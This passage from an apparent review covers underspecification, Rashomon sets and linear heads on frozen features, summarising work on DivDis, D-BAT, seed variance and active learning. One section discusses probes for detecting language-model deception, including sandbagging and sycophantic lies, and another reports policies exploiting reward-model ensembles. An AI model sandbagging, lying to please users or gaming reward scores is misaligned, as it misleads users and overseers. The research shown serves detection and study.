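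The three-feature example from the section on near fit is harder. Once the method has chosen the half-and-half direction, neither the difference between shape and background nor graininess carries any information about the source labels, so the source data give no reason to prefer either as the second direction. If we keep only two directions, we might keep graininess and lose the difference between shape and background, which separates the concepts.

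Chen and colleagues analyse how many directions to keep. With few directions, a small number of target labels determines the classifier fairly precisely, but the directions may leave out something the target task needs. In their experiments, a single direction often worked best when the target data resembled the source, while larger shifts required more directions and more labels.

The method improved on fitting a linear head to all the frozen features, mainly when labels were scarce. On Living17, a set of animal pictures whose subtypes differ between source and target, the method reached 91.2% accuracy with one target label per class, against 87.1% for the ordinary head. With five labels per class, the gap shrank to 0.4 points (99.2% against 98.8%). On satellite images (FMoW) with two labels per class, the method reached 28.7% and the ordinary head 24.0%.

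Neither of these datasets is fully confounded. The four-picture collages are, and Chen and colleagues also tested those with 2 to 128 labels per class, but published the results as graphs without exact accuracies. They chose the number of directions, between 1 and 1,024, using a labelled validation set from the target data, so someone with only two labels per class would need another way to choose it.

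### Aligned AI's tank demonstration

The company Aligned AI applied the same general idea to a version of the tank parable. In the undated post *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman describe collecting pictures of tanks on bright days and of forests without tanks on dark days. They fine-tuned CLIP, a pretrained image network, on these pictures. The resulting classifier separated the training pictures perfectly but failed on unlabelled pictures in which tanks and brightness were less strongly linked. In a random sample of 30, most of the pictures it ranked at the "tank" end had no tank.

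Leask and colleagues' algorithm then produced a second classifier that fitted the labels differently. To show the difference, they picked the unlabelled pictures on which the two classifiers disagreed most strongly. They report that the two most extreme pictures were enough for a person to see that one classifier responded to brightness and the other to tanks. The second classifier also sorted the unlabelled pictures correctly.

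This is close to the ambiguity detector that Taylor and colleagues had asked for. But the post omits the loss function, the number of pictures, the accuracy, how the algorithm found the second classifier, and whether the two classifiers share features. A reader who asked for technical details was told that the algorithm implemented the company's earlier ideas about concept extrapolation and that the specifics would be in a forthcoming paper. The demonstration also uses an ambiguity that its creators had built in, so it illustrates how the procedure should work but is weak evidence of how often the procedure would succeed on an ambiguity nobody had anticipated.

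### Dependence on the unlabelled data

All of these methods except Project and Probe need unlabelled data, and for DivDis and D-BAT the choice of data largely determines the result. If the unlabelled photographs contain only cows on grass and camels on sand, the animal and background heads make the same predictions on all of them, so no disagreement term can separate the heads.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* measured this effect by varying the spurious ratio, which is the share of examples the unintended rule labels correctly. On the joined digit and vehicle images, D-BAT worked best when the unlabelled data had a spurious ratio of 0, and DivDis worked best at 0.5. At other ratios, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Changing the weight of the disagreement term or the number of models did not recover the lost accuracy.

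Unlabelled data that differ from the target data can still work, but how well depends on the dataset. For the digits joined to clothing, Pagliardini and colleagues replaced the unlabelled coats and dresses with other kinds of clothing, and accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 89.0%. For the digits joined to vehicles, replacing the cars and trucks with animals and other objects reduced accuracy from 73.3% to 58.0%, not far above chance.

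Another proposal, from *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, is to estimate the spurious ratio and mix the two disagreement losses accordingly. This also requires some labelling, because the ratio depends on the true labels. If the first head follows the unintended rule, its accuracy on a small random sample of labelled target inputs estimates the ratio.

Invariant learning has a similar limit. It uses labelled data from several environments, such as different farms, to find features that predict the label in the same way in all of them. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that if the unintended cue behaves the same way in every environment, even unlimited data may not identify the right features. A few diverse environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

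### Disagreement without meaning

Heads can also disagree in ways that don't correspond to any concept. Suppose the unlabelled data are two photographs, a cow on sand and a camel on grass, so the correct answers are "cow, camel". Three other classifiers answer "cow, cow", "camel, camel" and "camel, cow". Any two of them agree on at most one photograph, so they count as diverse, but none gets more than one right. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* proves more generally that, for n unlabelled inputs, there can be 2n − 1 classifiers that fit the training data and agree with each other on at most half of the inputs, none of which is right on more than half.

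The proof assumes that the class of models can produce any labelling of the unlabelled inputs. A linear head on frozen features can do so when the features outnumber the labelled and unlabelled inputs together. A D-BAT head could then disagree with the first head on cows on grass as easily as on cows on sand. Using many more unlabelled photographs than features helps prevent this, as does limiting the size of the weights.

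Pagliardini and colleagues describe the corresponding problem in deep networks. If source and target images are easy to tell apart, the second network can learn to recognise the target images and reverse its answers on them, without learning any new feature of the animals. Partly to avoid this, the researchers had to reduce α to as little as 0.000001 for large networks.

A defence of these methods is that training doesn't pick at random from the heads that fit the labelled data. Networks tend to learn some patterns much more readily than others, and the diverse models found by DivDis and D-BAT still followed those tendencies. Their success therefore depends on whether the network's tendencies suit the task. On Waterbirds-CC and on Office-Home, a dataset of household objects, the best combination of architecture and pretraining was 10 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the second best.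 The ranking of combinations changed between datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, did not predict it.

The best architecture can depend on the unlabelled data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* kept the training images fixed and ran D-BAT with two sets of unlabelled images, chosen to favour different architectures. A simple multilayer network scored 89.2% with the first set and 55.4% with the second, while a ResNet-18 scored 56.7% and 77.0%.

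For frozen features, the on-manifold constraint is a more direct defence because it excludes heads that differ only in directions where real images hardly vary. But it doesn't exclude a direction like graininess if real photographs vary in it. A person who looks at the photographs on which two heads disagree may therefore still find no difference between the heads that is worth asking about.

### Choosing the number of heads

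A DivDis user has to choose the number of heads before knowing how many concepts fit the labels. On the four-picture collages, average accuracy over the four tests was about 70% with two heads and about 73% with four. Two heads cannot specialise in all four pictures, so Teney and colleagues objected to methods tested mainly with two heads.

More heads can describe a simple Rashomon set fairly well. In a problem with two features, 20 linear DivDis heads covered the whole range of boundaries that fit the labels. The evidence from real images is less encouraging. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC stayed at 57.1% for D-BAT and around 50% for DivDis when the number of models rose from two to five, and DivDis got worse with 64 heads.

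Teney and colleagues suggest using the data to choose the number of models. They estimate how many independent directions the unlabelled data vary in and treat this as an upper limit. The estimate was about 24 for the collages and 12 for the frozen Camelyon17 features. Accuracy on the collages fell when they trained more than 24 models, and the gains on Camelyon17 levelled off at 10 to 14 heads. They also propose counting how many of the models reach a low loss as a possible measure of how much the labels leave undetermined, but they had not validated this.

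If none of the heads represents the intended concept, choosing between them can't recover it, but the labels used to choose can help detect this. Suppose a person labels 16 photographs on which two heads give opposite answers, where one head represents the animal and the other the background. If the person meant either of these, one head should get nearly all of the photographs right. If each head gets about eight right, that suggests the person meant something else.

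## Changing the head compared with changing the representation

Linear heads on the same frozen features can disagree only by using the information in those features differently. Pretraining the network again, or taking the features from another layer, could produce a different Rashomon set for the same labels. Most studies of this effect change the network and the head together, so we have to look at their designs to estimate how much disagreement a search over heads alone would miss.

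### Retraining from different random seeds

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They trained ResNet-50, an image network, from scratch 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On average, a pair of these networks disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied positions and settings.

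They also fine-tuned a larger network, BiT, 30 times from the same pretrained weights. Two copies disagreed on 6% of ordinary photographs and 25% of ObjectNet photographs. Shared pretraining may explain part of the lower disagreement, but BiT was also right more often (86.2% on ordinary photographs), which limits how often two copies can disagree.

The best-known language example is an older study, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, in which McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the head's initial weights and the order of the training examples. On held-out examples from the training source, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the nurse called the pilot" and "the pilot called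 the nurse", it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The copies with low scores tended to judge that one sentence implied another whenever it contained all of the other's words.

Retraining also left some errors hidden, because all 100 copies mislabeled the same 526 of the 9,815 ordinary examples. However, McCoy and colleagues think that some of the official labels are wrong.

Fine-tuning changed BERT's weights as well as the head's. If McCoy and colleagues had frozen BERT and trained a penalised linear head to convergence, all 100 runs would have produced the same head, with the same accuracy on swapped sentences. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers found that copies that used the word-overlap shortcut and copies that used syntax lie in separate valleys of the loss. A search over heads on one copy's features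 can't cross from one valley to the other, although some head on those features might still give answers similar to those of a copy in the other valley.

Some differences between seeds are due to luck with a particular test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each for a smaller and a larger BERT on a paraphrase task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, of which an estimated 0.21 would remain on an unlimited test set. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. A spread from 0% to 66% is far too wide to be explained by this kind of luck.

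D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. Based on their published F statistics, we estimate that the pretraining seed accounted for between about 16% and 55% of the variance in accuracy on their tests of sentence implication under distribution shift. Fine-tuning a single pretrained BERT many times would not have revealed this variance.

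### Reward models with different pretraining

A reward model scores a language model's responses by how much people would probably like them. Developers use the scores to choose responses or train the language model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed. They fine-tuned each version five times on each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The models were about equally accurate on data like their training data. For summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

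Eisenstein and colleagues had each reward model in a pair pick the best of the same 16 responses. Two models picking at random would agree about 6% of the time.

| Task and model size | Agreement, same pretraining seed | Agreement, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, smallest | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| Summaries, largest | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Helpful dialogue, smallest | 62.0% | 40.6% |
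| Helpful dialogue, largest | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Averaging the scores of several reward models helped more when their pretraining differed. Reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model compared it with a summary from the original language model. The larger model preferred the chosen summary 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had picked it, 87.3% when the scores of five models with the same pretraining seed were averaged, and 90.0% when the five had different pretraining seeds.

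However, all five models in an ensemble could have the same fault. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue model to maximise the ensemble's score, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. In a summarisation task, the same kind of training doubled the length of the summaries. The reward models all gave these changes higher scores, so the disagreement between their scores did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the outputs far from the preference data, into a region where all the models extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

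### Why heads on the same features can all be wrong

D'Amour and colleagues analysed a theoretical network that matches the frozen-feature setting exactly. Its first layer is random and never trained, and its linear head has the smallest weights that fit the data. Two such networks with different first layers have the same error on ordinary inputs, but a small shift in the inputs, chosen to increase one network's error, can triple it while barely affecting the other's. Retraining the head would not reveal this difference, because for a given first layer only one head fits the data with the smallest weights.

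Features can hide ambiguity by omitting information or encoding it weakly. In the earlier example of cow photographs, let the animal feature *a* and the background feature *g* each be +1 or −1. Suppose we accept every head that has a weight norm of at most 3 and scores every training photograph at least 1 on the correct side. The table shows which labels the accepted heads give a cow on sand, for networks that output different features.

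| Features | Accepted heads | Heads with no limit on the norm |
|---|---|---|
| *a* and *g* | Cow or camel | Cow or camel |
| 0.1*a* and *g* | Only camel | Cow or camel |
| *a* and 0.1*g* | Only cow | Cow or camel |
| *g* alone | Only camel | Only camel |

With features 0.1*a* and *g*, a head needs a weight of at least 5 on the animal feature to label the cow on sand correctly. The limit excludes such heads, so all the accepted heads agree, and they are all wrong if the labels were meant to indicate the animal. With *a* and 0.1*g*, the accepted heads all agree on the opposite label. Only a comparison of the two networks reveals the ambiguity. If the network outputs only *g*, relaxing the limit makes no difference, because a cow on sand and a camel on sand have identical features.

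D'Amour and colleagues found a real example of this in genetics. Linear models often predict a trait from many genetic variants. Some variants nearly always occur together, so researchers group them and keep one from each group. D'Amour and colleagues trained 1,000 linear models of eye pressure on mostly British people, each with a different choice of variants. The models did about equally well on other British people but varied much more on people of other backgrounds, and performance on the two groups had a rank correlation of only 0.135. Searching over heads with any one list of variants would have missed this variation, because the list leaves out the alternatives.

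We could look for hidden ambiguity by computing a Rashomon set on each of several pretrained networks and counting an input as ambiguous if any two heads disagree on it, even heads from different networks. This would still give only a lower bound on ambiguity, since networks with different pretraining seeds can make the same mistakes, as the reward models did, perhaps because their pretraining data come from the same source. Methods that alter the network itself, such as DIVERSE, also start from one trained network.

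### Whether shared components produce shared failures

If many companies build on the same pretrained network, the same people may get wrong decisions from all of them. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this with the ratio

H = (share of people whom every model fails) / (product of the models' failure rates)

If two models each fail 10% of people independently, about 1% of people will be failed by both, and H is 1. If 3% are failed by both instead, H is 3. Dividing by the rate expected under independence makes it possible to compare systems with different accuracy.

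They first used tabular datasets about credit, employment and income to test the effect of shared training data. Models trained on the same people usually had a higher H than models trained on different people from the same source, even though the two groups of models had nearly identical error rates.

To study shared networks, Bommasani and colleagues used CLIP, a pretrained image network, to predict whether celebrities in photographs wore earrings and whether they wore necklaces. Linear probes, which are linear heads on frozen features, had a higher H than fully fine-tuned versions of CLIP. But networks trained from scratch on the celebrity photographs had the highest H, the opposite of what they had predicted. They suspect that training only on these photographs made both networks learn the same quirks of the dataset, while CLIP's much broader pretraining prevented this.

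Linear probes also had the highest H in a second experiment with the language model RoBERTa. Full fine-tuning and BitFit, which trains only the constant terms in the network, had about the same H, even though BitFit leaves 99.92% of the pretrained parameters unchanged. The number of shared parameters therefore does not by itself predict how often models fail together.

These results are consistent with the idea that heads on the same features tend to fail on the same inputs, but they are indirect evidence about Rashomon sets. The models in each comparison performed different tasks, such as detecting earrings and detecting necklaces, whereas the members of a Rashomon set fit the same labels. The four text datasets also had no people in common, so Bommasani and colleagues could compare failure rates only at the group level, for texts about men and texts about women.

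### Language-model probes on new data

Researchers now often train probes on language models' internal activations, for example to detect deception. Much of the recent evidence on whether these probes transfer comes from changing the training labels or the layer rather than the random seed.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, tried to predict language learners' proficiency from their essays. They used 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages, seven embedding models, and five kinds of probe, including small neural networks. The probes' agreement with the official proficiency levels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, averaged 0.587 when training and test essays came from the same nine collections, and 0.379 when the researchers held out one collection at a time for testing. The paper reports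 this as a 37.9% drop, but its averages imply 35%. The drop occurred with every kind of probe and every model size.

They conclude that the probes had learned properties of particular collections, such as topic and language. However, a baseline that used only essay, sentence and word length also fell, from 0.446 to 0.336, so part of the problem may lie in the labels. In some collections the label was the average of several ratings, and in another it was the level of the learner's course. "Intermediate" may therefore not mean quite the same thing in each.

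Probes for truthfulness fail in a more specific pattern. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with true and false statements of five types, including definitions, facts about the world and facts about fictional worlds. The probes had an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) above 0.95 on their own type and transferred well to the other four. On sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to match a user's stated belief, their AUROC was only about 0.55, barely above chance. A single probe trained on all the types of data did well on all of them.

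*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) is more pessimistic and argues against a universal truth direction. Most pairs of truth probes trained on different tasks had weight vectors with a cosine below 0.5, and probes transferred only when their weights were better aligned. Ying and colleagues reply that probes may fail to transfer simply because training did not find the shared direction.

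Cosines between weights can also mislead, as with the perpendicular heads that differed only in graininess. Ying and colleagues therefore used

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test features. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It explained 98% of the variation in how well one probe did on another's dataset, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is not very surprising. A probe trained on a dataset labels it almost perfectly, so any probe with highly correlated scores will do well there too.

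Changing the representation can reverse a probe's predictions even when the labels stay the same. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect from layer 4 of a language model onwards, but those between layers 4 and 10 labelled negated statements almost exactly backwards. Probes in the middle layers transferred well to negated statements. A probe trained only on early-layer features could therefore do very well on held-out simple facts but misclassify nearly every negated statement. Ying and colleagues found a similar effect of further training. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in a base model, but only 0.62 in its chat-trained version.

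Successful transfer can be misleading too. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies in all three subjects came from the same prompt template, so the probe may have detected the template rather than dishonesty. Testing it on new subjects can't show which it detected if the template stays the same.

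### Missing information or the wrong head

When a head fails on target data, the features may contain a suitable direction that the source labels did not single out, or they may contain no such direction. More careful labelling can solve the first problem, while the second requires different features. To tell them apart, we can keep the features frozen, train a new head on some labelled target examples, and test it on the rest. If the new head does well, the information was there. If it does badly despite having plenty of labels, then a linear head probably can't extract the concept from these features. (A nonlinear classifier might still be able to.)

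Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, ran this test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained probes on role-played deception and tested them on other kinds, including sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) and deceptive reports about insider trading. They also reduced the features to the top 100 principal components of the source data and selected smaller sets from those. The table gives AUROC scores.

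| Labels used to train the head | Features | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | All | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Source | 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Source | About 15 components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target | 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The target-trained heads show that the information was present. The heads on about 15 components also show that source labels alone were enough to train the weights of a good detector, once target labels had been used to remove the misleading features. To select components without target labels, Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe what each component seemed to measure and judge whether it would apply elsewhere. This worked fairly well for insider trading but recovered only a quarter of the possible improvement on sandbagging. Selecting the components that the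 source probe weighted most heavily did not help.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gives an example of features that lack the concept. It compares truth probes on a pretrained Llama model with probes on a copy whose weights are random. On held-out statements, the probes on the pretrained model had an AUROC of 1.0, while four types of probe on the random copy scored between 0.50 and 0.58. The comparison needs held-out statements because a head with thousands of weights could fit the training labels on either model.

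A head that performs well after training on the target data still doesn't prove that the source labels were ambiguous. It might contradict those labels, which would mean the two datasets have different labelling rules. To check, we can calculate the new head's loss on the source data or train one head on both datasets. Ying and colleagues' probe for all types of truth passes this stricter test, because a single set of weights fits both the ordinary truths and the sycophantic lies.

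### Last-layer retraining as a test

In image classification, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used this approach to find out what a network had learned from confounded labels. They trained networks on a version of Waterbirds in which, as in Waterbirds-CC, the background predicted every label. Accuracy in the worst combination of bird and background was only 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same networks reached 94%, close to the 95.5% of networks trained on birds without backgrounds. The networks had therefore learned to recognise the birds, but the last layer gave too much weight to the background. (They had started from pretrained ImageNet weights, which may have supplied much of the information about birds.)

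Kirichenko and colleagues propose Deep Feature Reweighting, the rival of DivDis mentioned earlier, which refits the head on a small dataset where all combinations are equally common. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why refitting helps. Refitting helped a great deal when the new data had a more balanced mix of combinations than the original data, but it did not improve on ordinary training when the mix was the same. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that a network's features behave differently on data it has not seen in training. The improvement instead comes mainly from labels for the unusual combinations, as we would expect if the original labels had left open the choice between bird and background.

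*Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that refitting the last layer on the original training data can also help, with a strong penalty that pushes most weights to zero. This is compatible with Hill and colleagues' result, since they used no such penalty. But a penalty can't identify the intended concept if the confounding is complete.

Refitting the head doesn't necessarily stop it from relying on the unintended feature. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports that, on medical data, refitting can improve accuracy in the worst group but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations. So if a refitted head does well, the features contain useful information about the intended concept, but the head may rely on other information too.

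Kirichenko and colleagues also found a case in which the features largely lacked the needed information. They trained networks from scratch on pictures that join a handwritten digit to another image, as in the tests of D-BAT. When the digit always predicted the label, the networks got every picture in the worst group wrong. A head refitted on balanced data still recovered the other image well when it showed clothing. When it showed a car or truck, the refitted head recovered the vehicle with high accuracy only if at least a few training pictures had broken the link between digit and vehicle. D-BAT's second network learned to use the vehicle with the help of unlabelled pictures, so the vehicle was learnable even though these networks' features mostly left it out.

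## What the size of the set does and does not imply

Some researchers expect a large Rashomon set to contain a simple and accurate model, some conclude that predictions about individuals are arbitrary, and some use the set as a source of possible meanings for the labels. All three conclusions can hold for the same set because each depends on a different measure of size.

### Large sets and simple models

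Semenova and colleagues argue that when many models fit well, some of them are probably simple, fair or easy to interpret. In one result, they treat the simple models as a random sample from a larger class. If 1% of the larger class belongs to the Rashomon set, a sample of 459 simple models has a 99% chance of including at least one model from that set. A developer could then search only the simple models and expect to lose little accuracy.

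The paper calls the random sampling artificial and also proves a version of the result without it. This version assumes that the loss changes smoothly as the model changes and that every model in the set has a simple model close to it. A larger set then has room for more of these simple models.

The sampling argument is useless for a head with many features and few labels. With 768 features and 100 random labels, a fraction of about 8 × 10⁻³¹ of all heads fits the labels on average, so the sample would need about 6 × 10³⁰ simple models. The argument from closeness works much better. Suppose every feature vector has length 1, and a head with a weight norm of 1 fits the training labels with a margin of 0.1. Rounding each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.007 changes any score by at most 0.0035 × √768, or 0.097, so the rounded head still gets every training label right. Dividing the rounded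 weights by 0.007 then gives small whole numbers, typically around 5 in size, because a typical weight is about 0.036.

Semenova and colleagues also compared five common algorithms on 38 classification datasets. Where the Rashomon ratio was large, the algorithms tended to perform similarly and to do well on test data. But the test data came from the same source as the training data, and the researchers concede that most of the theorems' conditions are hard to verify in practice.

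We also can't use simplicity to tell which concept the labels were meant to capture. In the cow example, the classifier that detects the animal and the one that detects the background are equally simple, because each uses one feature.

### Large sets and arbitrary decisions

Work on arbitrariness focuses on the person who receives a prediction. *Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) gives the example of a bail decision that may depend on which of several equally good models a developer happened to select. If some models in the set score a defendant above the threshold and others score the same defendant below it, the court can't cite the training records as its reason for preferring one label.

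Jain and colleagues object to calling this choice arbitrary. They follow Creel and Hellman, who count a model as arbitrary only if it doesn't serve the decision-maker's purposes, and conclude that no model in the Rashomon set can be arbitrary. They still think relying on a single model can be unfair, for instance because it is used repeatedly at scale.

Their conclusion assumes that a model which fits the training labels also does what its user needs. This is false when the labels fit more than one concept. The head that relies on the background classifies every training photograph correctly, but it is no use to someone who wants to find cows on a beach.

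Ganesh and colleagues divide developers' choices into intentional (made with an understanding of their effects), conventional (made out of habit or convenience) and arbitrary (such as a random seed). The seed makes no difference for a penalised linear head trained to convergence, so the choice of head depends mostly on conventions, such as a software package's default penalty or whichever pretrained network is popular. A developer who learns that the penalty favours heads that use the background over heads that use the animal can change it intentionally.

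### Large sets and candidate meanings

*Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen et al., 2022) describes a classifier trained on red squares and blue circles, where the user may have wanted it to classify by shape or by colour. If the features encode both properties, the Rashomon set contains a head that classifies by shape and another that classifies by colour, but ordinary training returns only one head.

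The candidates can differ considerably. Parikh describes models by Feng and colleagues, some of which recognised a tiger by its appearance ("orange", "stripes"), others by its behaviour ("stalker", "hunter") and others by its surroundings ("jungle", "bush"). However, Feng and colleagues had trained these models to use different named attributes, whereas a set of linear heads has no such names attached.

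### Why volume does not count concepts

The argument about simple models depends on volume, or on how many separate balls fit inside the set. The argument about arbitrary decisions depends on how the heads classify a particular input, and the search for meanings depends on the number of distinct hypotheses.

Confusing these measures can produce apparent contradictions. Semenova and colleagues state that the Rashomon ratio tends to increase with the margin between classes, while Parikh writes that large margins reduce multiplicity. Both can be right, because a wide margin leaves room for more boundaries, which increases the volume, but most of these boundaries are far from typical examples of either class, so the heads agree on those examples.

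Infinitely many heads can make the same predictions. Suppose we add a feature that is zero in every photograph anyone will ever take. A head can give this feature any weight without changing its predictions on those photographs, so without a penalty on the weights, the Rashomon set's volume becomes infinite.

A small Rashomon set can also contain heads that disagree on many inputs. If we allow only heads that use a single feature, the set in the cow example contains just the animal head and the background head, apart from rescaling. Among heads with a norm of 1, the set is two isolated points and has no volume, but the two heads disagree on every cow on sand.

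Without that restriction, the set is a single solid piece that connects the two concepts through a series of blends. The heads that closely match either concept may take up almost none of it. In 768 dimensions, less than 10⁻²³⁰ of the sphere of heads lies within 30 degrees of any given direction. (Heads outside that region may still behave similarly on real photographs, if they differ in directions in which photographs hardly vary.)

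### Grouping heads by their predictions

A more useful count treats heads as the same hypothesis if they give the same labels to a chosen list of inputs. Semenova and colleagues' pattern Rashomon ratio groups models this way, partly to deal with redundant features. If a dataset contains both age in years and age in days, many pairs of weights produce the same predictions, and grouping counts them once.

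That ratio groups heads by their predictions on the training inputs, so all the heads that fit every label fall into one group. To look for rival concepts, we have to group heads by their predictions on other inputs. The next table uses the original cow example, where the heads that fit cover half a circle, and adds one new photograph at a time.

| Photographs used for grouping | Groups | Share of the fitting heads in each |
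|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass (1, 1) | 1 | 100% |
| Add cow on sand (1, −1) | 2 | 50%, 50% |
| Add cow on slightly patchy grass (1, 0.8) | 3 | 50%, 46.5%, 3.5% |
| Add cow on mostly sandy ground (1, −0.2) | 4 | 50%, 27.8%, 18.7%, 3.5% |

If we group classifiers that make the same predictions on the new photographs, each photograph whose features are linearly independent of the earlier ones doubles the number of groups, although we started with only two concepts in mind. With 100 labelled photographs, 768 features and 668 new photographs in general position, there are 2⁶⁶⁸ groups.

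We can reduce the number by merging groups that disagree on, for example, less than 5% of the target photographs. The result depends on the threshold and the mix of photographs. If cows on sand make up 1% of the target data, merging at 5% could combine the animal head with the background head. Grouping also doesn't separate concepts from quirks, since a head that treats graininess as evidence against "cow" forms its own group if the list includes a grainy cow.

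### Which causes more labels remove

Parikh sorts the causes of the Rashomon effect into three categories. Statistical causes come from finite samples and noise, and weaken as data accumulate. Structural causes persist even with unlimited data of the same type, either because the loss has several minima or because the data lack information needed to choose between the models. Procedural causes are choices in the modelling process, such as stopping training early or restricting the class of models.

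Freezing the features and training a penalised linear head removes two of these causes: multiple minima and optimiser randomness. The next table applies Parikh's categories to the remaining causes.

| Cause | Category | More labels from the same source | Labels chosen where heads disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few labels | Statistical | Help | Usually help faster |
| Random labelling errors | Statistical | Help | Help, but may need repeating |
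| Concepts that always agree in the source | Structural | No effect | Help, if conflicting inputs exist |
| Choice of penalty | Procedural | Help only in directions the data cover | Help in the directions chosen |

Parikh compares the structural case to partial identification in econometrics, where a quantity can lie anywhere in an interval no matter how much data of the same kind researchers collect. Narrowing the interval requires a different kind of data, such as a labelled cow on sand, or an extra assumption, such as that the background doesn't matter.

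The difference between statistical and structural causes can be small. If 1% of the source photographs break the link between animal and background, labeling about 300 at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

Even purely statistical multiplicity can persist as data grow, depending on how we define the slack. If the loss is summed over examples, a fixed slack becomes stricter as labels accumulate, and the ellipsoid shrinks in every direction the data cover. If the loss is averaged, a fixed slack always admits heads that are worse by that amount, even with infinite data.

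### How many answers it takes

Suppose the set contains k hypotheses and a person answers yes-or-no questions about labels without error. There are 2^m possible sequences of m answers, and each sequence can identify only one hypothesis. We therefore need at least log₂ k answers to be sure of finding the right hypothesis, or at least four for a set of 16. If the hypotheses are equally likely, log₂ k is also a lower bound on the average number of answers.

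Four yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of 16 hypotheses only if each input divides the remaining hypotheses evenly. If each hypothesis labels a different photograph "yes" and all the others "no", we may need 15 answers. If a tenth of the answers are wrong at random, each carries about 0.53 bits of information instead of one, so reliable identification takes at least about 1.9 times as many answers as it would without errors.

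How we count hypotheses also has to depend on what we want to know. In the earlier example, predicting all 668 new inputs could take 668 answers, while choosing between animal and background takes one. A large set therefore doesn't by itself mean that a developer needs many more labels.

### Query bounds for linear classifiers

Learning the whole boundary takes far more labels than choosing between two concepts. With one feature, we can sort 1,000 unlabelled inputs and use binary search to find where the label changes, which takes about ten labels. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) reviews how far this reduction in labels extends to d features and proves new limits. In the table, ε is the permitted error rate, p is the share of inputs in the rarer class and m is the number of unlabelled inputs to choose from. The formulas omit constants and some logarithmic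 factors.

| Setting | Order of labels needed |
|---|---|
| Random labels | d/ε |
| Chosen labels, no threshold | d · log(1/ε) |
| Chosen labels, with a threshold and a rare class | at least d/(p · log m) |
| Labels for any point in feature space, with a threshold | min(1/p, 1/ε) + d · (a power of log(1/ε)) |

For 768 features and an error rate of 1%, the first formula gives 76,800 labels and the second about 5,100 (with base-2 logarithms). The second number can't be reduced much, because describing a linear classifier to within ε takes about d · log(1/ε) bits and each label provides at most one bit.

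These reductions in the number of labels depend on the features following a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian. They also largely disappear when the head has a threshold and one class is rare. If 1% of the photographs show camels, finding the first takes about 100 labels. In many dimensions, two random inputs are almost at right angles, so the first camel barely helps the learner find the second. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the learner needs roughly d examples of the rare class before their average points in a useful direction. The learner could avoid needing so many labels only if the pool of inputs grew exponentially with a power of d.

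The last row of the table avoids it by letting the learner request a label for any point. That is difficult with frozen features, because an arbitrary list of 768 numbers may not correspond to any photograph a person could label. Starting with a few known examples of the rare class is more practical, and it removes the term min(1/p, 1/ε) from that row.

### Uncertainty sampling with pretrained models

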